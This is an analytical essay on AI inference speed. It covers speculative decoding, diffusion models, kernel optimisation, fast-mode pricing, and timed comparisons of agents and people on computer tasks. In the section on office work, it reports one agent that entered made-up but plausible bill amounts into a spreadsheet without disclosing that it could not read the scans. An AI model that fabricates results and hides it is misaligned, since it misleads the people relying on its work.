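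The chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, however, and a new model needs a new chip. To make the weights fit, the designers stored them in 3 or 6 bits each, which made the model's answers somewhat worse. Eight billion weights is also very few by current standards, so the record is weak evidence of how fast large models can run. The record exceeds LIMINAL's rough limit of 10,000 tokens a second, but that limit applies to much larger models on many chips, and Taalas avoids synchronisation between chips by using just one.

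A model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 375 chips of the same capacity. If its data had to pass through all of them in turn, at the 2 microseconds per hop that Chieng gives for wafers, the links alone would limit it to about 1,300 tokens a second. The chips would then lose most of their speed advantage over other hardware, but the model would still run 14 times as fast as a person's thoughts, counted as if they were written out in full.

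### Guessing ahead

Engineers can also get more than one token from each forward pass. The best-known method is speculative decoding, which works like this:

1. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens.
2. The large model runs one forward pass over the text and all the guesses. It can process them together because they already exist, just as it processes a prompt. The pass gives the large model's own probabilities at every position.
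3. The software checks the guesses in order. If the small model gave a token probability $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the software accepts it with probability $\min(1, p/q)$.
4. At the first rejection, the software throws away the remaining guesses and picks a replacement from a corrected version of the large model's probabilities. If it accepts every guess, it takes one further token from the same pass.

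Suppose the small model guesses "on the red mat", where each word is one token. The software accepts "on" and "the", rejects "red" and picks "old" instead. The large model has run once and the text has grown by three tokens, "on the old", and the next round starts from there.

The rule for accepting and replacing guesses gives every possible text exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone, so the method doesn't reduce quality. A poor small model only reduces the speedup, because fewer of its guesses are accepted.

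If the software accepts each guess with probability $a$, independently of the others, and the small model makes $k$ guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass is

$$\frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, this comes to 3.4 tokens. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, and the text appears 2.8 times as fast. At an acceptance rate of 50%, it appears only 1.6 times as fast. Adding more guesses soon stops helping, since even an unlimited number would yield only five tokens per pass at an acceptance rate of 80%.

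Measured gains are similar. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google, who published the method in 2022, made an 11-billion-weight model run two to three times faster than with ordinary decoding. A DeepMind group soon made Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model in Steinhardt's calculation, 2 to 2.5 times faster. The method works because a chip serving one user has plenty of unused arithmetic capacity to check guesses. A chip processing a large batch is already using that capacity, so the gain shrinks.

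Multi-token prediction needs no separate small model. Engineers train the large model to predict several tokens ahead, usually by adding a few extra layers or outputs, and then use those predictions as guesses. DeepSeek-V3 predicts one extra token this way. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives an acceptance rate of 85–90% for these guesses and says the model generates text 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass at those rates, so the extra prediction adds very little time.

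Researchers at Meta trained models to predict four tokens at once, which made them up to three times faster. Their larger models were better at programming than ordinary models trained on the same data, but their smallest ones were worse. This is encouraging because large models need the extra speed most.

### Writing many tokens together

Diffusion language models start with a block of placeholders or random tokens and improve the whole block over several passes, rather than writing strictly from left to right. A model that finishes a 256-token block in 16 passes averages 16 tokens per pass. Each pass needs more arithmetic than a pass that generates a single token, but the chip still reads the weights only once. Using fewer passes is faster, but the model can't base its choice of one token on the others it chooses in the same pass, so the text may become inconsistent if there are too few.

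Mercury 2.5, a diffusion model from the start-up Inception, ran at 1,178 tokens a second in early November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. Only Celeris-1 was faster, at 1,581, and the third-fastest model ran at 428. Mercury took 3.6 seconds to begin its response and another 0.4 seconds to generate 500 tokens, so doubling its generation speed would cut the total wait only from about 4 seconds to 3.8.

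No model this fast has yet matched the ability of the leading models in published scores. Mercury 2.5 and Celeris-1 had no score on the ability index. The third-fastest model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, scored 14, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at its highest setting.

Google's comparison for Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model from May 2025, gives a clearer idea of the loss. The model averaged 1,479 tokens a second, excluding a 0.84-second delay at the start. It scored 89.6% on a set of short programming problems, almost the same as the 90.2% scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that generates text in the ordinary way. On difficult science questions, the diffusion model got 40.4% right and Flash-Lite got 56.5%. Google didn't publish the size of either model, so part of the difference may come from something other than diffusion. The results make diffusion look promising for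 code but don't establish that it can match ordinary generation on hard reasoning.

### Removing the gaps between operations

Better software can make the same model run faster on the same chip. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues at Stanford tested how well common software uses a GPU that serves a single user. They chose Llama 3.2 1B, whose 1.24 billion weights take up 2.48 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so memory bandwidth would allow about 1,350 forward passes a second. Two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, used at most half of that bandwidth.

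The inference programs lose time because they divide a forward pass into about a hundred kernels, small programs that run one after another. A kernel can't start until the slowest part of the previous one has finished. Starting it takes about 1.3 microseconds, even with Nvidia's method for reducing the delay, and the chip then waits for the first weights to arrive. With seven kernels in each of 16 layers and 5 microseconds lost per kernel, the gaps add 0.56 milliseconds to every token, which alone would cut the speed from 1,350 to about 770 tokens a second.

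Spector and colleagues replaced all these kernels with a single one. Each of the GPU's processors follows a list of instructions that the software prepares in advance. A processor can start loading the weights for its next instruction while it finishes the current one. Shared counters record which results are complete, so an instruction can begin as soon as its inputs are ready, without waiting for all earlier instructions to finish.

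The new kernel used 78% of the H100's memory bandwidth. It ran almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM and over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang, with a 32-token prompt, 128 generated tokens and no speculative decoding. The model kept its 16-bit weights, so the gain didn't come from lower precision. On the newer B200, the kernel ran more than 3.5 times as fast as vLLM, and a forward pass took less than 0.68 milliseconds, which works out to about 1,500 tokens a second.

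The B200 has enough bandwidth for about 3,000 passes a second, so the kernel reached only half the limit set by bandwidth on that chip. But waiting for weights now took only 30 of the roughly 600 microseconds in each pass. Storing and reloading the intermediate results took 250 microseconds, mainly because of memory latency. For such a small model, more bandwidth would therefore help much less than lower latency.

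A small model exaggerates the problem because each of its operations takes so little time. With the same 5 microseconds lost per kernel, the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B would lose 2.8 milliseconds per token. On a single chip, this would hardly matter beside the 42 milliseconds it takes to read the weights. On eight H100s, it would lower the speed in Erdil's simplified calculation from 155 to about 108 tokens a second. The gaps therefore matter most to customers who spread a model over many chips for speed. Dan Fu, who replied to Dettmers's essay, belongs to the Stanford group. In this experiment, the unused capacity he had pointed to did slow down individual answers.

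### How long texts slow a model down

Long prompts lengthen the wait for the first token. In full attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the prompt's length quadruples the number of comparisons. In 2026, Epoch AI measured how much this affects commercial GPT and Claude models.

The researchers sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, turned reasoning off and asked for a one-word answer. They put a new random number near the start of each prompt, so that the service couldn't reuse its work on the rest of the text from an earlier request. They also shuffled the order of the lengths to keep busy periods from distorting the comparison. Then they fitted the curve

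$$t = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma x^2$$

where $t$ is the time to first token in seconds and $x$ is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. The term with $\gamma$ captures the extra slowing at long lengths. It was clearly positive for all the GPT models they tested. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was close to zero. Opus 5 was also consistent with a straight line, but its times varied so much that a moderate curve is possible.

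The fitted curves give these times:

| Model | 50,000 tokens (s) | 850,000 tokens (s) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.9 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.3 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 | 20 |

At these lengths the two families don't differ much, but the gap would grow if companies offered much longer contexts. Adding 10,000 tokens to a million-token prompt slows GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.32 seconds and Sonnet 5 by 0.13 seconds. At ten million tokens, the same addition would slow Sol by 2.2 seconds, if the curve still holds that far beyond the measurements.

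The times include network delays and queues, so they don't isolate the time spent on attention. Epoch AI thinks the straight lines suggest that the Claude models use a design that relies less on full attention. Open models use several such designs. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use about three linear-attention layers for every full one, which cuts the quadratic part of the work by a factor of four. Other models attend only to selected earlier tokens or to a window of recent ones. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead limits the length of the text, by default condensing its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens.

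All of these speeds are far above human reading speed. At 5.6 tokens a second, a person would need about 42 hours to read 850,000 tokens, which GPT-6 Astra reads in 27 seconds. If Sol's curve continued indefinitely, a person would catch up at about 17 billion tokens, after 97 years of reading without a break. Even this comparison overstates human ability, because a person couldn't remember most of the text.

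Long texts slow the generation of the answer too, though by LIMINAL's calculation the effect is small when many chips share the KV cache.

### Measured speeds beside the calculated limits

Ordinary services run well below the limits that Erdil and LIMINAL calculated. Only open models can be compared, because the comparison requires knowing a model's size and design. The measured speeds below are from Artificial Analysis in early November 2026. Hermes 4 405B is a retrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, so it has the same limit. The limit for Llama 70B is from Erdil's simplified formula with 26 H100s, and the other two are from LIMINAL.

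| Model | Measured tokens a second | Calculated limit | Measured speed as a multiple of clipped inner speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 41 | 776 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 234 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 204 | 5,000 | 24 |

The calculations could still be roughly right despite the gap, because they assume that one user has a large group of chips to themselves, while commercial services share fewer chips among many users. LIMINAL's speeds are also probably somewhat too high for existing software.

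The Cerebras result for Llama 3.1 405B is a better test, because the company built its hardware for speed. The model ran at 969 tokens a second, which is above LIMINAL's limit of 776 for 128 chips with HBM3e and below its limit of 1,690 for chips with SRAM. This roughly fits the calculation. The model also ran about 24 times as fast as the ordinary service for Hermes 4 405B, which has the same number of weights. This is strong evidence that the slower speed isn't a physical ceiling.

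Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the slower capable models in the November table, produces 30 tokens a second, which is faster than typing, talking, silent reading, clipped inner speech and the fastest recognition of flashed words. The only human rate that many services don't exceed is the estimated 93 tokens a second for thoughts written out in full. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 750 tokens a second, is eight times faster than that, and Llama 3.1 405B, at 969, is about ten times faster.

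When a leading model answers slowly, it is therefore usually because it writes a lot. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra has a wait of 348 seconds, long enough to generate about 23,000 tokens at its standard speed. If the fast mode on Nvidia's GPUs made all of that reasoning eight times faster, the wait for the same reasoning would drop to about 44 seconds.

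## Prices, and the choice between speed, cost and quality

OpenAI sells the same model, GPT-6 Astra, at several speeds. Customers can pay six times the standard price for text that arrives up to eight times as fast, or half the standard price if they can wait up to a day. Critics of the hardware-ceiling argument say present speeds are an economic choice of this kind. They are right over a wide range of speeds, because a provider can speed a model up or slow it down by changing how many customers share the chips.

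### How sharing slows each user down

Adding users to a batch makes each token cheaper, but the chips must read another KV cache for each added user, so the forward pass takes longer and everyone's text arrives more slowly. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), the early version of the LIMINAL study, calculated both extremes for a machine with 128 chips. The last column below is the total divided by the speed per user.

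| Model and length of text | Speed with one user (tokens/s) | Speed per user when full (tokens/s) | Total when full (tokens/s) | Users when full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B, 4,000 tokens | 776 | 28 | 337,000 | 12,000 |
| Llama 405B, 128,000 tokens | 743 | 42 | 16,000 | 380 |
| Llama 70B, 4,000 tokens | 2,100 | 42 | 822,000 | 20,000 |
| Llama 70B, 128,000 tokens | 1,900 | 42 | 26,000 | 620 |

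The figure of 42 tokens per second recurs because the calculation adds users until their caches fill the memory. Each chip then reads all 96 gigabytes of its memory for every token, which takes about 24 milliseconds whatever the model. In the first row, the arithmetic for 12,000 users takes even longer.

A provider can also choose a point between the extremes. For Llama 405B with long texts, the same assumptions give a time per token, in milliseconds, of about

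$$t = 1.29 + 0.06\,b$$

where $b$ is the number of users. The first number covers reading the weights and synchronising the chips, and the second is the time to read one user's cache. The cost of a token is proportional to $t/b$, since the users split the cost of the machine.

| Users | Tokens a second for each | Cost per token, compared with a full machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 743 | 21 times |
| 20 | 402 | 2 times |
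| 100 | 137 | 1.15 times |
| 380 | 42 | 1 |

A private machine is very expensive, but users can get most of its speed for much less. When 20 users share a machine, each gets nearly ten times the speed they would get on a full one, at twice the cost. Davies and colleagues give a more extreme example for the 70B model with short texts. Slowing each stream by 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second, raises throughput per watt nearly thirtyfold.

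These calculations are idealised, but measurements show the same trade-off. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the software company Databricks, in which larger batches gave a model with 7 billion weights 14 times the throughput at 4 times the latency.

This arithmetic favours large shared services. Suppose each customer generates text for ten minutes a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. Keeping 380 streams busy would take about 55,000 customers. A firm with 100 such users would keep less than one stream busy on average, so running its own machine would cost more than 20 times as much per token. Sparse models need even more customers. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of its 256 main experts, so in a batch of 3,200 requests each expert processes only about 100 tokens.

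Most people therefore use AI on machines shared by many users, and providers have had little reason to make those machines generate text much faster than people read. Lian and colleagues put the industry's target for fluent text at 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second, which is roughly two to four times the rate of silent reading. Ordinary chatbots run at speeds not far from human rates partly because people are reading their output.

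### What it costs to keep people from waiting

The same study measures how much total work a provider gives up to keep its service responsive. When a long prompt arrives, a server can process it all at once, which delays everyone else's answers, or split it into chunks and generate some tokens for other users between them. Small chunks keep the waits short, but the chips have to read the weights again for each chunk.

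Lian and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H20 chips. They used 1,000 sessions of ten requests each, based on records of AI agents using tools. They removed the pauses between requests, so each session sent its next request as soon as it received the last reply. Then they varied the chunk size from 512 tokens to no limit and recorded the highest throughput.

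With texts of 8,000 tokens, the smallest chunks reduced total throughput by 15%. The loss grew to 40% at 32,000 tokens and 60% at 64,000, where throughput fell from 5,130 to 2,050 tokens a second. With chunks of 8,192 tokens, which the team treats as a normal commercial setting, throughput on the longest texts fell only to 4,260 tokens a second, a loss of 17%. (The study gives 20.4% because it divides the difference by the lower figure.) When requests arrived two seconds apart on average, as they might from people, the loss was under 2% because the machine had spare capacity.

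The upper part of the 60–93% range of losses in the abstract comes from earlier work on stricter targets. The team's own prototype, which drops the limits meant to protect human users, gained only 5.3% over a standard program and 1% over another. At ordinary settings, then, keeping the system responsive seems to sacrifice fairly little performance.

Lian and colleagues call the lost throughput a "human tax" and argue that it is unnecessary for agents, since no person watches their text appear. For an agent, the finish time of the whole job matters, and on a crowded machine that depends mostly on total throughput. This argument is good for a company running thousands of routine jobs but weaker for a single urgent job, which would still finish sooner in a small batch. If providers take the advice, individual streams may get slower as agents replace chat, even as total throughput rises.

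### What faster service costs

Providers began to sell this trade-off openly in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes it as the same model in "a faster inference configuration", with no change in ability. Vercel, which resells access to Claude, adds in *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* that each request gets more computing power. This is consistent with smaller batches, though Anthropic doesn't publish the details.

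Anthropic's premium for speed fell quickly. Its price list puts a million tokens of fast output at $150 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but $50 for Opus 4.8. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* gives the standard price for Opus 4.8 as $25, so the same advertised speed-up now cost double the standard price. OpenAI also charges double its standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol to run up to 2.5 times as fast, according to its *Fast mode*.

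OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, puts a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra at $50 in the standard mode and $300 in Ultrafast mode. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate in Ultrafast until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March. OpenAI is unlikely to expect its own costs to double on that date, so these premiums are a poor guide to what the extra speed costs the company.

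Customers can also pay more to spend less time in a queue, or get a discount for waiting longer. Google's *Priority inference* lists four levels of service, and Google promises answers within seconds at the most expensive one. Google says the cheaper Flex level uses off-peak capacity. OpenAI charges half price if customers can wait up to 24 hours for results.

| Service | What the customer gets | Price compared with standard |
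|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6 Astra | Up to 8 times the speed | 6 times |
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.6 | Up to 2.5 times the speed | 6 times |
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.8 | Up to 2.5 times the speed | 2 times |
| OpenAI Fast, GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 2.5 times the speed | 2 times |
| Google Priority | First place in the queue | 1.75 to 2 times |
| OpenAI background request, GPT-6.2 Astra | Result within 2 hours | 0.7 times |
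| OpenAI background request, GPT-6.2 Astra | Result within 8 hours | 0.6 times |
| Google Flex | Result in about 1 to 15 minutes | 0.5 times |
| OpenAI and Google batch services | Result within about 24 hours | 0.5 times |

Only the first four rows concern serial speed. The others mainly change how long a request waits before the chips start on it.

Whether the premium is worth paying depends on who is waiting. GPT-6 Astra's wait at the highest effort setting is 348 seconds, which Ultrafast could cut to 44 seconds at its full advertised speed. The roughly 23,000 tokens of reasoning cost $1.15 at standard rates and $6.90 in Ultrafast. The customer therefore pays an extra $5.75 to save about five minutes, or $68 per hour saved. Fast mode would cost about $20 per hour saved if it reaches 2.5 times the speed with this model. A firm might well pay either rate for a programmer who has nothing else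 to do, but not for a report that nobody will read until morning.

Providers can make speed even cheaper by running urgent requests on the same chips as requests that can wait. Lian and colleagues cite a scheduling program called BROS that cut the latency of urgent requests by 74% and reduced the throughput of the others by 11%.

All these premiums buy faster output from the same model at the same quality, so standard speeds aren't the fastest the hardware allows. The premiums don't show how much faster a model could run at an unlimited price, since providers sell only the speeds they expect enough people to buy. The speeds they guarantee are modest. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists minimums of 50 tokens a second for GPT-5, a model from 2025, and 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

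### When computing capacity is short

A shortage of chips slows AI down even if the chips are as fast as before, because more users have to share each machine. In the Llama 405B example, raising the number of users on a machine from 100 to 200 lowers each user's speed from 137 to 75 tokens a second. Beyond about 380 users, the memory is full and new requests have to queue.

Providers ration speed in several ways. OpenAI first offered Ultrafast to a small group of customers and said in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) that it would expand access "as capacity grows". If a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI runs some of that customer's Fast requests at standard speed and price. It advises large customers to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Google also moves excess Priority requests to the standard level. OpenAI may refuse requests at its cheaper Flex level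 when it lacks capacity, so customers who pay the least tend to wait longest in a shortage.

A provider could also save capacity by reducing the reasoning its models do. Users suspected Anthropic of this in the spring of 2026, when Claude seemed to get worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports their theory that the company was moving scarce computing power to newer models. Anthropic said it had lowered the default level of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, but denied that a lack of capacity was the reason. Less reasoning produces answers sooner, so a shortage could in principle lower quality without making AI look slower.

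Adding chips or charging more for faster service relieves a shortage, but neither would overcome a limit on the speed of a single stream.

### Barnett's argument that buyers will wait for quality

Even with plenty of fast chips, buyers may not want the fastest possible AI. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued this in an online discussion when GPT-4 was a leading model. Barnett saw a trade-off between the speed and quality of thinking, and no fundamental reason why it should favour minds that run far faster than people. GPT-4 produced tokens more slowly than GPT-3.5, yet many people preferred it because its answers were better. Barnett expected people to give more capable models larger and harder problems, and to accept long waits for good solutions.

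Barnett also argued that the laws of physics could favor either slower or faster models. If physics allows extremely useful models that are very large, people will build them and accept the latency, but if it allows extremely useful models that are very fast, people will give up some quality. We can't tell which kind buyers will want from how far today's machines are from a physical limit.

Barnett doubted that AI would think more than about 100 times as fast as a person in jobs such as running a company or constructing a building. On the most complex decisions that hold back the economy, Barnett guessed that AI would settle within a factor of 10 to 100 of human latency. It might even be slower than people on some very important tasks, because the quality of the decision would matter so much. Barnett called this guess speculative and expected the pattern to last at least until AI had automated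 most human labour.

None of this requires a hardware ceiling. A simple model shows how buyers could keep waiting even as machines improve. Suppose a decision is worth $V$, and thinking about it for $T$ hours on a machine of speed $k$ adds $aV\ln(kT)$ to its value, so that each doubling of the thinking adds the same amount. Suppose also that delay costs a share $g$ of the value each hour. If computing is cheap, the buyer chooses $T$ to maximise

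$$aV\ln(kT) - gVT, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad T = \frac{a}{g}$$

The formula does not contain the machine's speed, so a buyer with a machine ten times faster waits just as long and gets ten times as much thinking. By the same formula, a person and an AI system would spend equally long on the same decision. But the AI's answer would be better, and the AI could have matched the person's answer $k$ times sooner. Barnett's forecast can therefore come true without AI being slower than people at equal quality.

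The other participant in the discussion thought Barnett's reasoning was very unlikely to hold once AI was driving extremely rapid growth. If the economy doubled in size every few weeks, people or machines would have to design and build physical structures very quickly, and the thinking behind them would have to be much faster too. Faster growth means a higher $g$ in the formula. Suppose each doubling of thinking time improves a decision by 0.1% of its value, and delay forgoes the growth that value would have had if it grew with the economy. The best thinking time is then about 15 days if the economy doubles every 20 years, and about 84 minutes if it doubles every four weeks.

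A fast-growing economy would shorten the wait by a factor of about 260, to 84 minutes. This is a strong reply to Barnett, but 84 minutes is still a long time for a machine, and the result depends on the assumed value of extra thinking. That assumption is the weakest part of Barnett's case, because nobody knows whether thinking a thousand times longer keeps improving a decision. Once a model has found the right answer, more thinking adds nothing, so a faster machine would finish sooner.

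The critic also predicted that, for various applications, people would much prefer models that generate tokens much faster than humans, and would often choose speed over quality. Barnett agreed that such applications exist and gave the example of arithmetic, which computers already do far faster than people. They disagreed about jobs like a chief executive's. The critic said the argument was about those jobs too, but that the prediction about tokens would be easier to check soon.

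### What customers have chosen since

The clearest test of Barnett's view was the Claude Code change that users complained about. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the tool's default effort from high to medium because long waits made the program seem frozen to some users. It restored the old setting on 7 April, after users said they would rather have more intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks, and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, also said that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for business customers despite the extra tokens and latency, according to Fortune (2026).

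These users wrote software, where a mistake can waste more time than a slow answer, so their preference may not hold for everyone. Still, it is what Barnett predicted. The long waits that customers now accept at the highest effort settings also support the prediction. So does Google's *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, which suggests using the Flex service for agents that "think" in the background. The half-price services are weaker evidence, because their customers accept delay to save money and don't get a better answer.

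The critic's prediction has also come true. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* describes a smaller version of a coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. Anyone who picks it over the full model gives up some ability for speed. OpenAI says Ultrafast is useful for repairing a failed computer system, spotting fraud, talking to customers and helping shoppers before they lose interest. Its researchers used to start batches of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, OpenAI expects them to run several rounds in a working day.

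That last example is closer to the jobs Barnett had in mind. Research is difficult and quality matters a lot, but each result determines what to try next, so a delay holds up everything after it. Anthropic recommends its standard mode for long runs by an agent working alone, and its fast mode for tasks such as live debugging, where a programmer is waiting for each step.

Customers also don't always have to choose between speed and quality. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of waiting times, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Forty minutes is still longer than most people would have waited for a chatbot in 2023.

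OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the price of each speed but not how many tokens they sell at it. Their price lists show that some buyers want speed and others will wait, but not which group is larger. Sales of fast modes for the hardest work would be a better test of Barnett's forecast. The forecast would look weaker if companies mostly used the extra speed to get the same answers sooner, and stronger if they used it for longer reasoning with the same wait.

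## Timed comparisons of AI systems and people on the same task

In 2025, an AI agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs in a document, which should take a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds. In another 2025 study, agents finished office tasks more than eight times as fast as freelance professionals. The first agent used the on-screen interface one small step at a time, while the agents in the second study mostly wrote programs.

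### Short desktop tasks

The 12-minute example comes from *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), which tested two leading open-source computer-use agents, Agent S2 and GTA1. At each step, the agent takes a screenshot, a language model decides what to do next, and software moves the mouse or types. The agents ran on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a test of 369 short jobs in ordinary programs such as a browser and a spreadsheet. One task was to create a user account with access to a single folder. Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes, and GTA1 took almost twice as long.

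Abhyankar and colleagues didn't time any people. They estimated the 30 seconds themselves, and for the full set of tasks they worked out the fewest steps a person would need. They report that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This range is the best agent's success rate (41.4%) divided by its score after a penalty for inefficiency (15.6% or 9.6%, depending on how one counts steps). The lower scores also include a penalty for steps wasted on failed tasks, so the excess on successful tasks was probably smaller.

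In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed people who knew the tasks and had practised them. On 113 tasks in programs such as LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP, AI agents took 5 to 50 times as long as these people. The agents also completed fewer than 10% of the most complex tasks. The researchers then let an agent explore each program in advance and store the procedures that worked, so that it could plan a whole task at once instead of replanning at every step. This software change alone closed about 80% of the speed gap.

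By September 2026, the best agents had beaten the published human figures for both speed and score on OSWorld. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) tested 56 combinations of model, settings and agent software on 50 representative tasks, using identical virtual machines. Timing started when the agent received its instructions and ended when it stopped or reached a limit, and the averages include failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 89.5 seconds per task and scored 90.8% with partial credit, completing 87.2% of the tasks in full. The published figures for people are 112 seconds and 72.4%.

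This lead is narrow. Only six of the 56 combinations beat people on both average time and score. Kimi K3 at its highest effort was almost as accurate as Astra but took 444 seconds, about four times as long as people. The human figures also cover all 369 tasks rather than the 50 that the agents attempted, and a practised operator might still beat Astra. But in little more than a year, agents went from taking many minutes on these tasks to roughly matching people, so the slow agents of 2025 are poor evidence for a permanent ceiling.

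### Where the time goes

In the 2025 study, language models accounted for nearly all of the delay. Planning took 53% of Agent S2's time and 75% of GTA1's. Most of the rest went to checks. Agent S2 spent 34% of its time reviewing the result of each action, and GTA1 spent 23% choosing between alternative plans. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took 3% and 1%.

Higher serial speed would have shortened only part of this time. At each step, the agents sent the model a history of all earlier steps, so the prompts kept growing and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Abhyankar and colleagues found that processing these long prompts took more time than generating the plans. Faster prompt processing would reduce that time, as would reusing the computation already done on the earlier history.

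Mistakes can matter more than the speed of any step. When GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine, its planning model correctly called for a click on a list in the settings, but the smaller model that turns plans into screen coordinates kept clicking near the browser's tabs. One such loop lasted 18 steps and wasted 27 minutes. Models ten times faster would still have wasted about three minutes, while an accurate click would have avoided the loop.

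An agent can finish sooner by thinking more if it then needs fewer model calls. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, at low and medium effort. At medium effort, it generated 4,125 tokens per task instead of 1,598, but it needed 33 model calls instead of 56 because it repeated fewer failed actions. The average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds, and the score rose from 34% to 58%. An agent's choice of method also affects its speed. On a task to clean up film titles in a spreadsheet, one run of GPT-6 Astra took 97 seconds entering formulas row by row, while another took 40 seconds by filling the whole column at once.

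| Part of completion time | Measured example | Effect of faster inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reading instructions, screenshots and history | Late steps up to 3 times as slow as early ones | Shorter if chips process prompts faster; higher serial speed doesn't help |
| Writing plans and reasoning | 1,579 tokens per task for GPT-6 Astra | Shorter with higher serial speed |
| Screenshots, actions and waits for programs | 1–3% of the time for the 2025 agents, 15% for GPT-6 Astra | None |
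| Unnecessary steps | 97 or 40 seconds for the same spreadsheet task | Each step is shorter, but the number stays the same |
| Retries | 27 minutes in one loop | Each retry is shorter, but the mistake remains |

Speeding up the computer that an agent operates can make the agent take longer to finish a task. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version of their system that returned a screenshot within milliseconds of an action, instead of after two or three seconds. This cut the time spent waiting for the computer from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average task time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99. Screenshots now sometimes arrived before a program had reacted. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and took 5.8 seconds to request a new one. Models trained on faster systems could probably avoid this problem.

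### One task at two speeds

The average OSWorld task shows how much a faster model would help. GPT-6 Astra at low effort completed it in about six rounds of looking and acting. The agent's side took 75.7 seconds, and the computer it was operating took 13.8. Artificial Analysis measured the model's serial speed at this setting as 50 tokens a second, so writing 1,579 tokens would take about 32 seconds. The other 44 seconds on the agent's side went on reading prompts and screenshots, network delays and the agent's own software, which comes to about 7.5 seconds per round. These averages already include retries, so the completion-time formula needs no separate term for them:

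$$T = 44 + \frac{1{,}579}{50} + 14 \approx 90\ \text{s}$$

At ten times the serial speed, the result is

$$T = 44 + \frac{1{,}579}{500} + 14 \approx 61\ \text{s}$$

The task finishes only about 1.5 times as fast. The split between reading and writing is approximate because the serial speed comes from a different test on a different date. If everything on the agent's side, including reading and network delays, took a tenth of the time, the task would take about 21 seconds, which is 4.2 times as fast as before.

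Even an infinitely fast agent would need 14 seconds. Most of that appears to be a fixed two-second pause after each round, which gives the program time to respond. But 14 seconds is an eighth of the human time, so these waits wouldn't stop a faster agent from finishing before a person.

### Office and software work

Agents have a larger lead in work they can do by writing programs. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 professionals through the freelance site Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks. The tasks included analysing a budget, checking attendance records, writing a job description and designing a logo. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers timed each attempt and used programs to check the results.

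The agents took 88.6% less time than the professionals. Giving up early also shortens an agent's time, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks that both sides had completed. The agents still took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. They also used 96% fewer actions on these tasks, mainly because a short script can replace hundreds of clicks and keystrokes.

However, the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the professionals'. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it entered made-up but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. The agents were faster at the tasks they could do as well as the professionals, but they failed at many others. These models are now old, and the gap in quality has probably narrowed.

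The human side of the comparison also included some AI use, since about a quarter of the professionals' recorded work involved AI tools. Professionals who used AI for individual steps worked 24% faster than those who used none, while those who handed whole tasks to AI worked 18% slower, partly because they had to check and correct the results.

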